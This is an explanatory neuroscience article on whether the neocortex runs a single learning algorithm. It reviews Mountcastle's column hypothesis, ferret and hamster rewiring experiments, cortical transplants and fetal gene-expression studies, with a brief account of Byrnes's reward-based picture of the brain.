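# Evidence for a uniform cortical learning algorithm, and what it means for steering brain-like AI

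## The claim that the cortex learns everything in one way

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every area of the mammalian cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm. Different areas of the adult cortex specialise in vision, hearing, movement, planning and speech. According to the hypothesis, they come to differ because they have different inputs, connections and settings. Neuroscientists have argued about this since the 1970s. AI researchers took an interest later, because a brain that relies on one general method should be easier to imitate than one that relies on hundreds of special ones.

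### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In mammals most of it is neocortex, which has six layers, and "cortex" usually means this part. Older parts, such as the hippocampus, have fewer layers. The neocortex's layers differ in the types and density of their neurons, and signals take a fairly regular route through them. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes the classic path, in which sensory input arrives in layer 4, passes up to layer 3, and travels from there to layer 4 of the next area. Layer 5 sends output to deeper structures that move the body, and layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus.

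The surface of the cortex is divided into areas, each with its own connections and main job. Korbinian Brodmann mapped them in the early twentieth century by the types and density of their cells, and his numbers are still in use. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) point out in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* that his area 4 is clearly specialised, since every voluntary movement has to go through it. Sight first reaches the cortex in the primary visual cortex (V1), and sound in the primary auditory cortex (A1).

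The thalamus lies deep in the middle of the brain and relays most sensory signals to the cortex. One cluster of its cells passes signals from the eyes to V1, and another passes signals from the ears to A1. The thalamus also receives signals from the cortex, and these arrive on far more fibres than the signals it relays.

The hypothalamus, a small region just below the thalamus, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and other functions that keep an animal alive. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and reflexes, but also has its own visual and motor circuitry. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the example of a brainstem circuit in mice that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The striatum helps to select actions, and the cerebellum helps to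 coordinate them.

### From Mountcastle to Hawkins

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered electrodes straight down through the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons along one vertical track responded to the same kind of stimulus at roughly the same place on the body. He called such a group a column. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found similar groups in the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons above and below one another responded most strongly to edges at the same angle.

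Mountcastle generalised from this at a meeting in June 1977 and published his paper the next year in *The Mindful Brain*, a volume he shared with Gerald Edelman. He proposed that columns everywhere in the neocortex process their inputs in qualitatively the same way. He saw "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory areas. In his view, an area is visual because of what it connects to. If he was right, anyone who worked out the local circuit in one area would understand much of how it works everywhere else.

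His evidence was anatomical. In the history *The life of the cortical column* (2016), Philipp Haueis highlights a count that found about 110 neurons per narrow vertical cylinder in all parts of the cortex. Further support came from studies of development, which showed that newborn neurons climb outwards along guide cells and settle in vertical bands.

None of this identified the operation that all the columns were supposed to perform. Ten years later, in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex*, Mountcastle (1988) still wrote that nobody could define precisely what any small area of neocortex does, and he listed whether operations differ between areas as an open question. Most neuroscientists today, according to Haueis, would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform vertical bands. Some species also lack columns yet have the functions that columns supposedly serve.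 These objections weaken Mountcastle's choice of the column as the unit more than the broader idea of a uniform algorithm, since a continuous sheet could run one algorithm without being divided into modules.

Jeff Hawkins brought the idea to people who build AI. According to the biography for his talk *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, he co-founded Palm and Handspring, designed the PalmPilot, and started a neuroscience institute in 2002. In his popular book *On Intelligence* (2004), he called Mountcastle's paper the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and credited it with the conclusion that all cortical regions perform "a common algorithm". *Vernon Mountcastle*, a page on the reference site Information Philosopher, notes that Mountcastle had written only of a similar "processing function". The change in wording matters because most AI readers took from Hawkins the idea of a common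 learning algorithm, which is the rule by which a circuit changes. A processing function is what the circuit does to its inputs at a given moment.

It reached them partly through *How uniform is the neocortex?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. The post quotes Hawkins's summary of Mountcastle at length and treats the answer to its title question as evidence for forecasting human-level AI. In a review, one reader credits the post with their first big shift towards thinking that one simple architecture could become general AI if scaled up far enough.

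### Four claims under one name

Arguments for uniformity tend to start from how the tissue looks and conclude that the cortex is a general-purpose learner. They make four separate claims along the way. The first is that cortical areas look alike (similar anatomy). The second is that they change by the same rule (one learning algorithm). The third is that their outputs are initially useless to the animal and become useful only through learning within its lifetime (learning from scratch). The fourth is that something in them changes durably, in a specific way, under specific conditions (plasticity).

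Similar anatomy does not guarantee a single algorithm. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) stress that decades of work have produced no consensus on whether one canonical circuit exists. In the paper's accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions*, they imagine two sets of layer 5 neurons with the same shape and position. Neurons in one set carry a molecular tag that makes them build or prune connections to cells with a matching tag. Those in the other carry a different tag and adjust their connections according to which cells fire together. An anatomist who looked only at shapes and layers would call the two circuits the same, even though their wiring follows different rules.

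One algorithm could also run on tissue that looks different. Byrnes notes that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. He takes this as a sign of one algorithm with some parts turned up or down, because two unrelated programs do not usually have a series of working intermediates between them. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since he is guessing at the computation from the anatomy.

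Learning from scratch is also independent of uniformity. Byrnes gives the deliberately extreme example of a cortex with 50,000 parts that each run a wildly different learning algorithm, though he does not believe the real cortex is like this. All the parts could still begin by producing noise and become useful only with experience, so the whole cortex would learn from scratch. The reverse case would be what some researchers call evolutionary pretraining, in which every area runs the same algorithm but the genome sets the starting connections so well that some areas do useful work before they have learned anything. Byrnes says he cannot see how a uniform cortex could do without learning from scratch, but pretraining seems coherent in principle, since two copies of one neural network can start from different weights. The pretraining view still faces the hard factual question of whether a genome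 of under a gigabyte has room to specify such starting connections.

Plasticity is the weakest of the four claims. In the mouse hypothalamus, a connection strengthens when the animal wins a fight, and after many wins the mouse becomes more aggressive. This circuit is plastic, but it works like a counter, with perhaps one adjustable quantity whose purpose the genome fixes in advance. A learning algorithm, as meant here, adjusts many quantities and would probably do better with more of them. All learning needs plasticity, but plasticity can occur without this kind of algorithm, so evidence that a brain region changes with experience does not show whether it learns from scratch or shares a learning rule with its neighbours.

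Even if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can supply the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the learning rate, including periods in early life when that rate is high. A randomly initialised neural network also has all of these, but its outputs are useless before training.

### Rewards and values

A circuit that starts out useless needs a signal that separates good changes from bad ones. Byrnes proposes that this signal comes from one of two subsystems in the brain. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth using circuits that the genome specifies, and it sends reward and other training signals to the rest of the brain. Byrnes is unsure how mainstream this picture is. In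 his experience, few neuroscientists have explicitly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

The vocabulary for such signals comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to the agent's situation. In an animal, a sweet taste might count as +1 and a burn as −5. Innate drives are circuits that make some states rewarding or aversive without prior learning.

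A value function is the agent's learned prediction of future reward. The standard definition adds up the rewards the agent expects from a situation *s* onwards and discounts the later ones:

V(*s*) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward ahead is a sweet taste worth 1, three steps away, the present situation has a value of 0.81. A refrigerator handle gives no reward itself, but it can gain a high value from the rewards that follow. The agent improves its estimates by comparing successive ones. When the reward it has just received plus γ times the estimated value of its new situation exceeds the estimated value of its previous situation, it raises the earlier estimate.

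Some agents only repeat whatever has been rewarded before. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns which actions lead to which situations, and it uses this model to try out plans before acting. A driver who finds a bridge closed and immediately pictures another route home does something similar. In Byrnes's view, the innate part of the brain supplies the reward function, and the learning subsystem learns both the model and the values.

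Some behaviour that people rightly call innate could be learned from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird tries out sounds, the brainstem scores them, and every healthy member of the species ends up with the song. Although each bird learns the song, it is as much a product of evolution as the bird's beak.

### How uniform?

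People who say that the cortex is uniform do not all mean the same thing, and at least three positions go by the name.

The strictest version of the claim is that the circuit is identical everywhere. In the classic formulation that Marcus and colleagues quote, the cortex repeats one adaptive filter whose properties are "identical for all neocortical areas". This is false as a description of the tissue. In *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022) follow the primate visual system forward from V1, where the six layers are most distinct. The layering changes area by area until, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, parts of the cortex have no layer 4. A defender of the strict version would have to argue that these differences don't affect the computation.

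Far more people hold the middle position, that the cortex uses one algorithm with settings, wiring and training signals that vary by area. A post in the forum thread *Evolution of the neocortex*, hosted by Hawkins's company Numenta, quotes Hawkins as writing that "common cortical algorithm doesn't mean there are no variations". Byrnes accepts a count of 180 distinguishable areas but still thinks uniformity is basically right, in the sense that a researcher who fully understood how one arbitrary area works should be well on the way to understanding all the others. Dean and colleagues discuss a narrower proposal by Andrew Saxe and others, which claims a common learning algorithm only for the primary sensory areas and doesn't cover planning or language.

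The middle position is hard to disprove, because almost any anatomical difference can be counted as a setting. The forum post gives clear cases at either end. Two image-recognition networks with different learning rates run the same algorithm, while a sorting routine and a database compiler plainly do not. The post also acknowledges a grey area between them, and the frontal cortex might fall in it. Byrnes's test is therefore probably the better one to use, since it could give a negative result.

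The loosest position comes from Marcus and colleagues, who suggest that the cortex draws on a stock of elementary computations and combines them differently from place to place. A few are widespread, such as gain control, in which a neuron's response is scaled by the activity around it. Others would cluster, with sensory areas perhaps rich in circuits for recognising patterns, and frontal areas in circuits for holding items in memory or for binding a word to its role in a sentence. They call this taxonomy a preliminary guess. They offer it as an alternative to uniformity, and it is a form of uniformity only in that areas share some computations. Tom Dean, who co-authored this proposal, had given the single-algorithm hypothesis qualified support two years earlier, in the 2012 paper.

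All three are opposed to evolved modularity, the view that natural selection gave the cortex specialised circuits for particular tasks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined mental modules by the inputs they accept and by how little they draw on the rest of the mind. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby defined them by the problems they solve, such as avoiding incest or tracking who returns favours. Byrnes also places Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum in this tradition.

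Specialised areas in the adult brain don't rule out a uniform learner, because one would produce them too. Dean and colleagues defend both a modular mind and a single algorithm. The dispute is over where the specialisation comes from, and one variant of modularity makes that hard to test. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares cortical areas to stem cells. Each area might carry several innate programmes and switch on the visual one when visual signals arrive. Such tissue would adapt well to a change of input without being a general learner.

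The table lists what each position predicts. It omits innate drives because they are compatible with every version of uniformity.

| Kind of evidence | Identical everywhere | One algorithm, local settings | Shared toolkit | Evolved modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouted input | New area does the job as well as the usual one | New area does the job, with flaws | Works between areas with similar tools | Works badly, unless the input triggers an innate programme |
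| Early development | No differences before input arrives | Early differences in wiring and settings | Early differences in learning rules too | Task-specific circuits before experience |
| Sensory loss or early injury | Any area can take over any job | Takeover where connections allow | Takeover among areas with similar tools | Lasting, specific deficits |
| Cell types and wiring | The same throughout | Variations on one circuit | Different local circuits behind similar anatomy | Distinct circuits for distinct tasks |
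| Other species | More copies of one circuit | More copies, with new settings | Old tools duplicated and altered | New modules for new problems |
| Computational theory | One model fits every area unchanged | One model fits once its settings change | Several models, each reused | A separate model for each task |

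## Rewiring experiments: giving a cortical area a different input

If a cortical area is visual only because visual signals reach it, as Mountcastle thought, then the auditory cortex should come to process vision when the eyes supply its input. In the 1980s two laboratories tried to test this in newborn animals, Mriganka Sur's with ferrets and Douglas Frost's with hamsters. Surgeons cannot splice the optic nerve into the auditory cortex, so both groups removed the places where growing fibres from the eye normally end and cleared a place nearby where the fibres could end instead.

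### The operation

In a normal ferret, fibres from the retina end mainly in the visual part of the thalamus and in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to turn the eyes and head towards things. Signals from the ears pass through a neighbouring midbrain structure, the inferior colliculus, to the auditory part of the thalamus.

The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the technique to Gerald Schneider. He destroyed the superior colliculus of newborn hamsters and found that the surviving retinal fibres grew into relays that normally receive few or no visual signals. Frost and Sur added a second cut that deprived the auditory or touch thalamus of its own incoming fibres, which made the new connections much more robust.

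In ferrets, the surgeon operates about a day after birth. Destroying the superior colliculus leaves many retinal fibres without a target, and severing the path from the inferior colliculus leaves room in the auditory thalamus. Retinal fibres grow into that space and connect with the cells there. These cells send fibres to A1 as they would in any ferret, so A1 develops with its usual thalamic wiring but receives signals from the eyes. O'Leary, in *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (1989), reports that the surgeons in the first ferret operations also removed V1 and the visual area next to it, which made the visual thalamus wither and took away the retina's other main destination.

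Ferrets are born very immature. On the day of the operation, the fibres from the thalamus have not yet entered the cortex proper and are still in a temporary layer beneath it. The experiments therefore test what a piece of cortex can become if it gets a different input almost from the start. Humans are much further along at birth. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, a study of people born blind who later gained sight, notes that a newborn hamster's retinal cells have only begun to send branches into the visual thalamus, whereas a newborn baby's visual pathways are comparatively mature.

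The same study suggests that the window for rewiring can close early. Auditory fibres grow into the visual thalamus in mice born without eyes, but researchers found no such growth in mice that lost their eyes just after birth, perhaps because spontaneous activity in the retina had already permanently changed the thalamus. Hamsters seem to be more flexible. After Izraeli et al. (2002) removed hamsters' eyes, sound activated the visual structures that had lost their normal input.

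### Single cells and maps

Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, recorded from one cell at a time in rewired A1, looking for neurons tuned to the angle of an edge like those Hubel and Wiesel had found in V1. Compared with cells in normal V1, the cells they found responded to a larger patch of the visual field, more weakly and after a longer delay. But they were about as selective for an edge's angle and direction of movement. Rewired A1 also had "simple" cells, which respond to an edge only in an exact position, and "complex" cells, which respond to it anywhere within their patch, in about the same proportions as V1.

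V1 also has a characteristic layout. The angle that cells prefer changes smoothly across its surface, except at points around which all the angles are arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether rewired A1 develops this layout too. They used 17 adult ferrets, six of which had been rewired as newborns. Active tissue reflects slightly less light, so they filmed the exposed cortex of four rewired and three normal ferrets while the animals viewed moving stripes.

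Rewired A1 had a map of angles with pinwheels, but only 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal V1. The regions that responded most to a single angle were larger and repeated less regularly than in V1.

The tuning of individual cells held up much better. Sharma and colleagues measured it with an index that treats each response as an arrow, adds the arrows and compares the length of the sum with the total response. In its standard form the index is

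OSI = |Σ R(θ)e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

where R(θ) is the cell's firing rate for stripes at angle θ. The angle is doubled because stripes turned by 180 degrees look the same as before. A cell that fires equally at every angle scores 0, and one that fires at a single angle scores 1. If a cell fires 20 times a second for vertical stripes, 10 times for each diagonal and not at all for horizontal ones, it scores 0.5. The scores of 42 cells in rewired A1 were statistically indistinguishable from those of 48 cells in normal V1. So were those of 31 cells in the anterior auditory field, a neighbouring area that receives signals both from the auditory thalamus and from A1.

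These cells also fired as strongly as V1 cells, at about 14 spikes a second on average, whereas Roe and colleagues had reported weaker responses. Sharma and colleagues recorded after imaging the cortex, so they may have placed their electrodes where it had already responded well, which could explain the difference.

The wiring within the cortex had also changed. In V1, long horizontal fibres link patches of cells that prefer the same angle. In a normal A1, they spread in a band along the line of cells that prefer the same sound frequency. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer that travels backwards along the fibres to show which cells connect to a given spot, and found that the pattern in rewired A1 was between these two.

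| Feature | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the connected region | 4.8 mm | 4 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Direction of greatest spread | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |
| Regularity of the spacing | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

Rewiring thus affected tuning and layout differently. An older experiment found the opposite pattern. When researchers artificially stimulated the optic nerve of young ferrets, so that its activity no longer reflected any real image, V1 cells ended up poorly tuned but their map looked normal. Together, the two results suggest that what cells respond to depends more on the input, while their arrangement depends more on the tissue. The evidence about arrangement is weaker, because the stimulation began late in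 development, when much of the map may already have been in place.

Normal auditory cortex is not purely auditory. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20 per cent of neurons in the primary auditory areas of ordinary ferrets are sensitive to visual stimuli, as are about half or more of those in higher auditory areas. The surgery may have amplified this existing input, which would have given rewired A1 a small head start. But Sharma and colleagues imaged A1 in two normal ferrets and saw no visual signal at all, so any native visual input is far too weak or scattered to produce a map like the one in rewired A1 by itself.

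### Two explanations for the same result

Before the maps were known, O'Leary offered two possible explanations for why touch or auditory cortex comes to respond like visual cortex. The simpler one is that primary sensory areas all process their input in much the same way, so A1 does to an image roughly what it would have done to a sound. The other is that the mature circuits normally differ, but visual input makes A1 develop differently. Even then, the areas must start out similar, or at least be able to develop in more than one way.

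The hamster results support the simpler explanation, that the sensory areas share a common circuit. In some of Frost's animals, where visual signals reached the touch cortex, single cells responded to both light and touch in the way appropriate to each, so one circuit was apparently serving both senses. The ferret results support the alternative, that the input changes the circuit, because visual activity had physically altered the horizontal fibres. Both explanations could be right for different parts of the circuit. The local connections that sharpen a cell's tuning could be common to all the sensory areas, while the longer ones adapt to the input.

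This difference matters for the uniformity hypothesis because only the first explanation implies that mature areas perform the same computation. The second fits the idea of a common learning rule somewhat better, because such a rule is supposed to build different circuits from different inputs.

### What the rewired animals could do

In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the rest of the brain can use signals from the cells in rewired cortex that respond to edges. They used ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so the experimenters could choose which hemisphere a light would reach.

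Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. The ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared on the side served by the normal hemisphere, and right when they heard a sound. The experimenters then showed them a light on the other side, where it would reach the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went left, as they had learned to do for light, although an animal that took the signal for a sound should have gone right.

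This alone did not rule out help from what remained of the ordinary visual pathway, so the experimenters destroyed the visual thalamus in the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets still responded as though they saw the light. When the experimenters then destroyed the auditory cortex on that side, the animals behaved as though blind in the half of the visual field which that hemisphere serves. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, although they saw less detail than with a normal visual pathway.

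The test shows that the ferrets classed the new signal with lights and not with sounds. Mind Hacks concludes from this that they had visual sensations, but the test can't establish that much. The ferrets might have classed the signal with lights because they had no strong association between activity in the rewired auditory cortex and hearing. That cortex had lost its normal input just after birth and had probably never processed much sound. The ferrets were also choosing between only two responses. The lesions do establish that the auditory cortex was necessary for visually guided behaviour, which recordings alone could not have shown.

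Frost, Denis Boire and colleagues reached a similar result the same year with a harder task. They trained rewired hamsters to tell visual patterns apart, which requires using the shape of what they see rather than just detecting a light. The animals learned about as well as normal hamsters, and they lost the ability after their auditory cortex was removed.

*Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex* (Sur and Rubenstein, 2005) describes a result from the same kind of surgery in mice, but with a different explanation. Normal mice learn to fear a sound much faster than a light. Rewired mice learned to fear a light about as quickly as normal mice learn to fear a sound, because the auditory thalamus connects directly to the amygdala, a structure involved in learned fear. The surgery gave visual signals access to this existing route. Since the route bypasses the cortex, the result does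 not count for or against a uniform cortical algorithm. It illustrates that a signal's effects can depend on where it is sent, whatever the cortex learns about it.

### Moving the tissue instead of the input

Rewiring leaves the cortex in place and changes its input. Other researchers instead transplanted a piece of cortex from a fetal rat into a different part of a newborn rat's brain.

The touch cortex of rodents is a good site for transplants because it is easy to recognise. Its fourth layer contains clusters of cells called barrels, which visual cortex lacks. There is one barrel for each large whisker, and they are arranged like the whiskers on the face. Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary moved visual cortex from late-stage fetuses into the future barrel region of newborn rats. The transplants developed structures resembling barrels once fibres from the touch thalamus had grown into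 them. O'Leary reported this result in his 1989 review, and the full paper followed in 1991.

The input seems to determine even the number of barrels. Some strains of mice have extra whiskers, and their touch cortex forms an extra barrel for each extra whisker that has enough nerve fibres. Cutting the nerve fibres from the face early enough prevents barrels from forming.

Transplants also take on the outputs of their new location. In young rats, layer 5 cells throughout the neocortex send fibres towards the spinal cord, and the cells outside the touch and motor areas later withdraw them. Visual tissue transplanted to the motor region kept these fibres permanently, while motor tissue transplanted to the visual region withdrew them and kept a connection to the superior colliculus, a normal target of visual cortex. Of the experiments in this group, these best support Mountcastle's remark about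 the motor cortex, because they extend the argument beyond the senses. However, they showed where the fibres went and did not test whether a rat could use transplanted visual tissue to control a skilled movement.

A similar change occurs in monkeys without a transplant. When researchers removed the eyes of macaque fetuses about halfway through gestation, the visual thalamus lost about half its neurons and V1 shrank to match. A strip of cortex that would normally have belonged to V1 developed the layers and connections of the visual area next to it. So in macaques, as in rodents, the border between two areas depends partly on how much input arrives.

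O'Leary cautioned that interventions like these prove only that an area's features "are not irreversibly predetermined", because an area might start with a strong bias that an unusual input can override. He expected researchers to find molecular differences across the early cortex, and they have since found gradients of gene activity that help to lay out the areas before any input arrives. The transplants also came from fairly late fetuses and went into other parts of the neocortex. The older limbic cortex, which lies outside the neocortex, carries a surface molecule during development that O'Leary's survey did not find in the neocortex, so tissue may be less interchangeable between the two.

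### Are the results decisive?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, relied heavily on the rewired ferrets when he argued on LessWrong that the brain is a universal learning machine. He also cited blind people who echolocate and devices that deliver images through touch on the tongue. He considered this combined evidence decisive against evolved modularity, at least in the cortex. The human cases raise problems of their own, but the ferrets are his cleanest evidence because the experimenters controlled the input.

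One commenter objected that rewired areas never perform as well as the areas that normally handle the input, and that those areas are still there, so the brain might simply have learned to send the new signals to them. Cannell replied that researchers had recorded directly from the rewired auditory cortex. The recordings are good evidence that A1 responds to vision, and the lesions show that the behaviour depends on A1. A1 could still pass its results to other areas for further processing, but in the first ferret operations there was no V1 left to receive them.

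The poorer performance is weaker evidence against a uniform algorithm than it seems, because some of the detail may be lost before the signals reach the cortex. Sharma and colleagues report that most of the retinal cells that connect to the auditory thalamus are W cells. These generally convey coarser information than the X and Y cells that give V1 its main input. A normal V1 with the same input might do no better, but no one can say how much of the deficit the input explains without making that comparison.

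Sur and Rubenstein note that the rewired cortex retains vestiges of its auditory connections and that its visual map is somewhat poorer than normal. These traces of the original area are hard to reconcile with the view that the circuit is identical everywhere, but the middle position would predict them. They also count slightly against the stem-cell version of modularity, because a complete switch to an innate visual programme should have produced a normal visual map. However, the programme might run imperfectly on tissue that had already started to become auditory, so the ferret experiments do not rule out this form of modularity.

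The commenter also asked why a general learner would put each function in the same place in almost every individual. Cannell answered that the wiring determines the location, and that V1 becomes visual because visual input arrives there. The experiments on rewired animals support this. These animals had the usual consistent layout before surgery, yet A1 took on another sense afterwards. A consistent layout is therefore weak evidence that the areas are specialised from the outset.

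A more serious problem for Cannell's argument is that tuned cells and orderly maps like those A1 developed can emerge from quite simple rules. Christoph von der Malsburg showed in 1973 that a simulated sheet of neurons develops groups of cells tuned to the same angle if connections strengthen between cells that are active together and the total strength of the connections is limited. Such a rule may well operate throughout the sensory cortex, but a full learning algorithm would also have to determine how cells use errors, how they learn sequences and how rewards affect them. Two areas could share the simple rule and differ in all the rest. The trained ferrets and hamsters don't settle this either, because they learned which response earned a reward, and that learning could have happened in the striatum.

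Adapting to vision can also impair how the auditory cortex processes sound. Sarah Pallas, who co-wrote the ferret studies, later found with Yu-Ting Mao at Georgia State University that auditory tuning and the map of sound frequencies deteriorate when visual inputs reach the auditory cortex. Even if cortical areas share a learning rule, each area has limited capacity to process both senses.

Sur's claim was more modest than Cannell's. He told Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

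The results rule out the simplest form of evolved modularity, in which only the tissue of V1 can build circuits for detecting edges. They also make the strictest form of uniformity very hard to maintain. They best fit the narrow claim by Saxe and others that primary sensory areas share a learning algorithm, provided that "algorithm" means at least the rules by which these areas organise themselves around their input. The broader middle position, which covers the whole cortex, is compatible with the results but gets little direct support from them. The same goes for the shared toolkit that Marcus and colleagues proposed, since areas that deal with similar signals would have similar tools. A1 and V1 are about as favourable a pair for rewiring as an experimenter could pick, because both receive a rich stream of sensory signals from the thalamus, in which neighbouring fibres tend to be active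 together.

### How to test areas for planning and language

In 2005, Sur and Rubenstein still listed the formation of higher-order areas among the problems for future work. The anterior auditory field of the rewired ferrets is slightly closer to a higher-order area than A1 is, since it gets part of its input from A1, but it is still a sensory area.

Some researchers have tried to look beyond the senses by using different tissue or a different output. A grant proposal listed on Grantome, a database of research funding, described a plan to transplant both motor and visual cortex into the barrel region of newborn rats. If motor tissue formed barrels as readily as visual tissue, the similarity between cortical areas would extend to tissue that doesn't normally specialise in a sense.

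AAU's *Retraining the Brain's Vision Center to Take Action* reports an experiment that changed a cortical area's output. Researchers in Berkeley, New York and Lisbon connected a few neurons in each rat's visual cortex to a computer that turned their activity into a tone. The rats learned to produce the tone that earned a reward. Reward can therefore shape the activity of visual neurons much as it does that of motor neurons, even in animals whose brains developed normally. But the computer turned the neurons' activity into an action, and some of the learning may have taken place elsewhere in the brain.

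A stronger test would be whether sensory tissue can do something that sensory cortex is not thought to do well. Planning depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and one simple component of planning is remembering information after it has gone from view. Experimenters could replace the prefrontal cortex of newborn rats with visual cortex from fetuses. Once grown, the rats would see a cue, wait several seconds and choose a response that depended on the cue. A comparison group would receive fetal prefrontal tissue in the same place, so that experimenters would not mistake damage from surgery for a limit of visual tissue. They would also have to silence the transplants during the wait to check that the rats were relying on them.

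If one algorithm runs throughout the cortex, the two groups should perform about equally well. If frontal areas have their own memory circuits, as Marcus and colleagues suspect, the group with visual transplants might fail the task even if the transplants connect to all the right places. An easier variant would redirect retinal fibres to the part of the thalamus that supplies the prefrontal cortex, then check whether prefrontal cells become tuned to edges. This would be less informative, because it would show only that planning cortex can do sensory work, and the doubt is mostly about whether sensory cortex can do planning.

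Rewiring experiments cannot settle the question for language, because laboratory animals don't have language. The closest substitute is to study people whose blindness, deafness or early brain injury has changed what input the cortex receives or how much cortex remains.

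## What is in place before experience: genes, early activity and infant brains

The rewired auditory cortex in Sur's ferrets kept traces of its usual wiring, so it must have had some distinctive features before signals from the eyes arrived. Developmental biologists have long disagreed about what causes these early differences between areas.

### Protomap and protocortex

Dividing cells called progenitors produce cortical neurons deep in the fetal brain, and the neurons then migrate outwards. Pasko Rakic's protomap hypothesis, proposed in the 1980s, holds that the progenitors already form a map of the future areas. Signalling molecules spread from a few sources, so each progenitor is exposed to a mixture that depends on its position, and it passes this positional information on to its neurons. O'Leary's rival protocortex hypothesis holds that the neurons at first form a uniform sheet, and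 that outside influences, above all the fibres arriving from the thalamus, turn parts of it into areas.

One way to test the two hypotheses is to keep thalamic fibres out of the cortex. In mice that lack the gene *Gbx2*, thalamic neurons don't mature properly and their fibres don't reach it. The cortex still has its broad subdivisions, according to the review *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025). This favours the protomap, but the mice die at birth, so nobody knows how far their cortical areas would have developed without thalamic input.

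Other experimenters changed the signals inside the cortex by altering FGF8, a protein released at the front of the developing forebrain. Raising its level in mouse embryos expands the frontal regions and shrinks those further back, while lowering it moves the boundaries between regions forwards. Adding a source of FGF8 at the back of the cortex produces a partial second copy of the touch cortex's barrel field. Thalamic fibres grow into the copy too, so changing the cortex's own chemistry can redirect its input.

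Two genes that control other genes, *Emx2* and *Pax6*, similarly influence the layout. They are active in opposite gradients across the early cortex. Without *Emx2*, areas towards the front and sides expand and those towards the back and midline shrink, while the reverse happens without *Pax6*.

The thalamus also shapes the cortex. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity cross the mouse thalamus, and more frequent waves enlarge the matching primary area of the cortex. Input from the visual thalamus also drives differences in gene expression between V1 and higher visual areas. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues conclude that genes within the cortex set the broad subdivisions, while thalamic fibres control finer distinctions within each sense. *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species* similarly reports that intrinsic programmes come first and thalamic signals later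 refine the borders.

The second barrel field is the most interesting of these results for uniformity. If one misplaced signal, FGF8, can turn a patch at the back of the cortex into a touch area, that patch probably did not differ much from normal touch cortex before. But the stem-cell version of modularity could also explain the result, because FGF8 might switch on an innate touch programme that every patch of cortex carries.

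### Gene activity in the fetal cortex

Most of this evidence comes from mice, but *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (Qian, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) mapped more than 18 million cells in cortical tissue from ten human fetuses aged 15 to 34 weeks. Its main method labels the messenger RNA of several hundred chosen genes in intact slices, which shows which of those genes are active in each cell and where the cell sits.

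The broad types of excitatory neuron, the cells that activate others, were spread fairly evenly from front to back. But when the researchers divided these types more finely, they found that 22 of the 49 subtypes that had finished migrating became gradually more common towards either the front or the back. Subtypes of progenitors and of neurons that were still migrating were not clearly more common in any area.

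The border between V1 and its neighbour V2 was an exception to these gradual changes. At 20 weeks the two areas look the same under an ordinary microscope, but their neuron subtypes changed abruptly at the border in every layer. Some V1 subtypes occurred in no other area the team sampled. At 18 weeks the two areas differed only modestly.

Vision cannot have created this border, since a human fetus doesn't open its eyes until about 26 weeks. Qian and colleagues suspect thalamic input because the border was absent among progenitors and migrating neurons, which suggests that the neurons diverged after reaching the cortex. They also note that V1 neurons in rodents shift towards a V2-like state when visual input is disrupted. Thalamic fibres arrive by week 14 at the latest and carry spontaneous activity, so they might have created the border, but fetal tissue can only show when a difference appears,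 not its cause. The team also couldn't locate the primary touch and auditory areas precisely, so V1 may be less exceptional than it seems.

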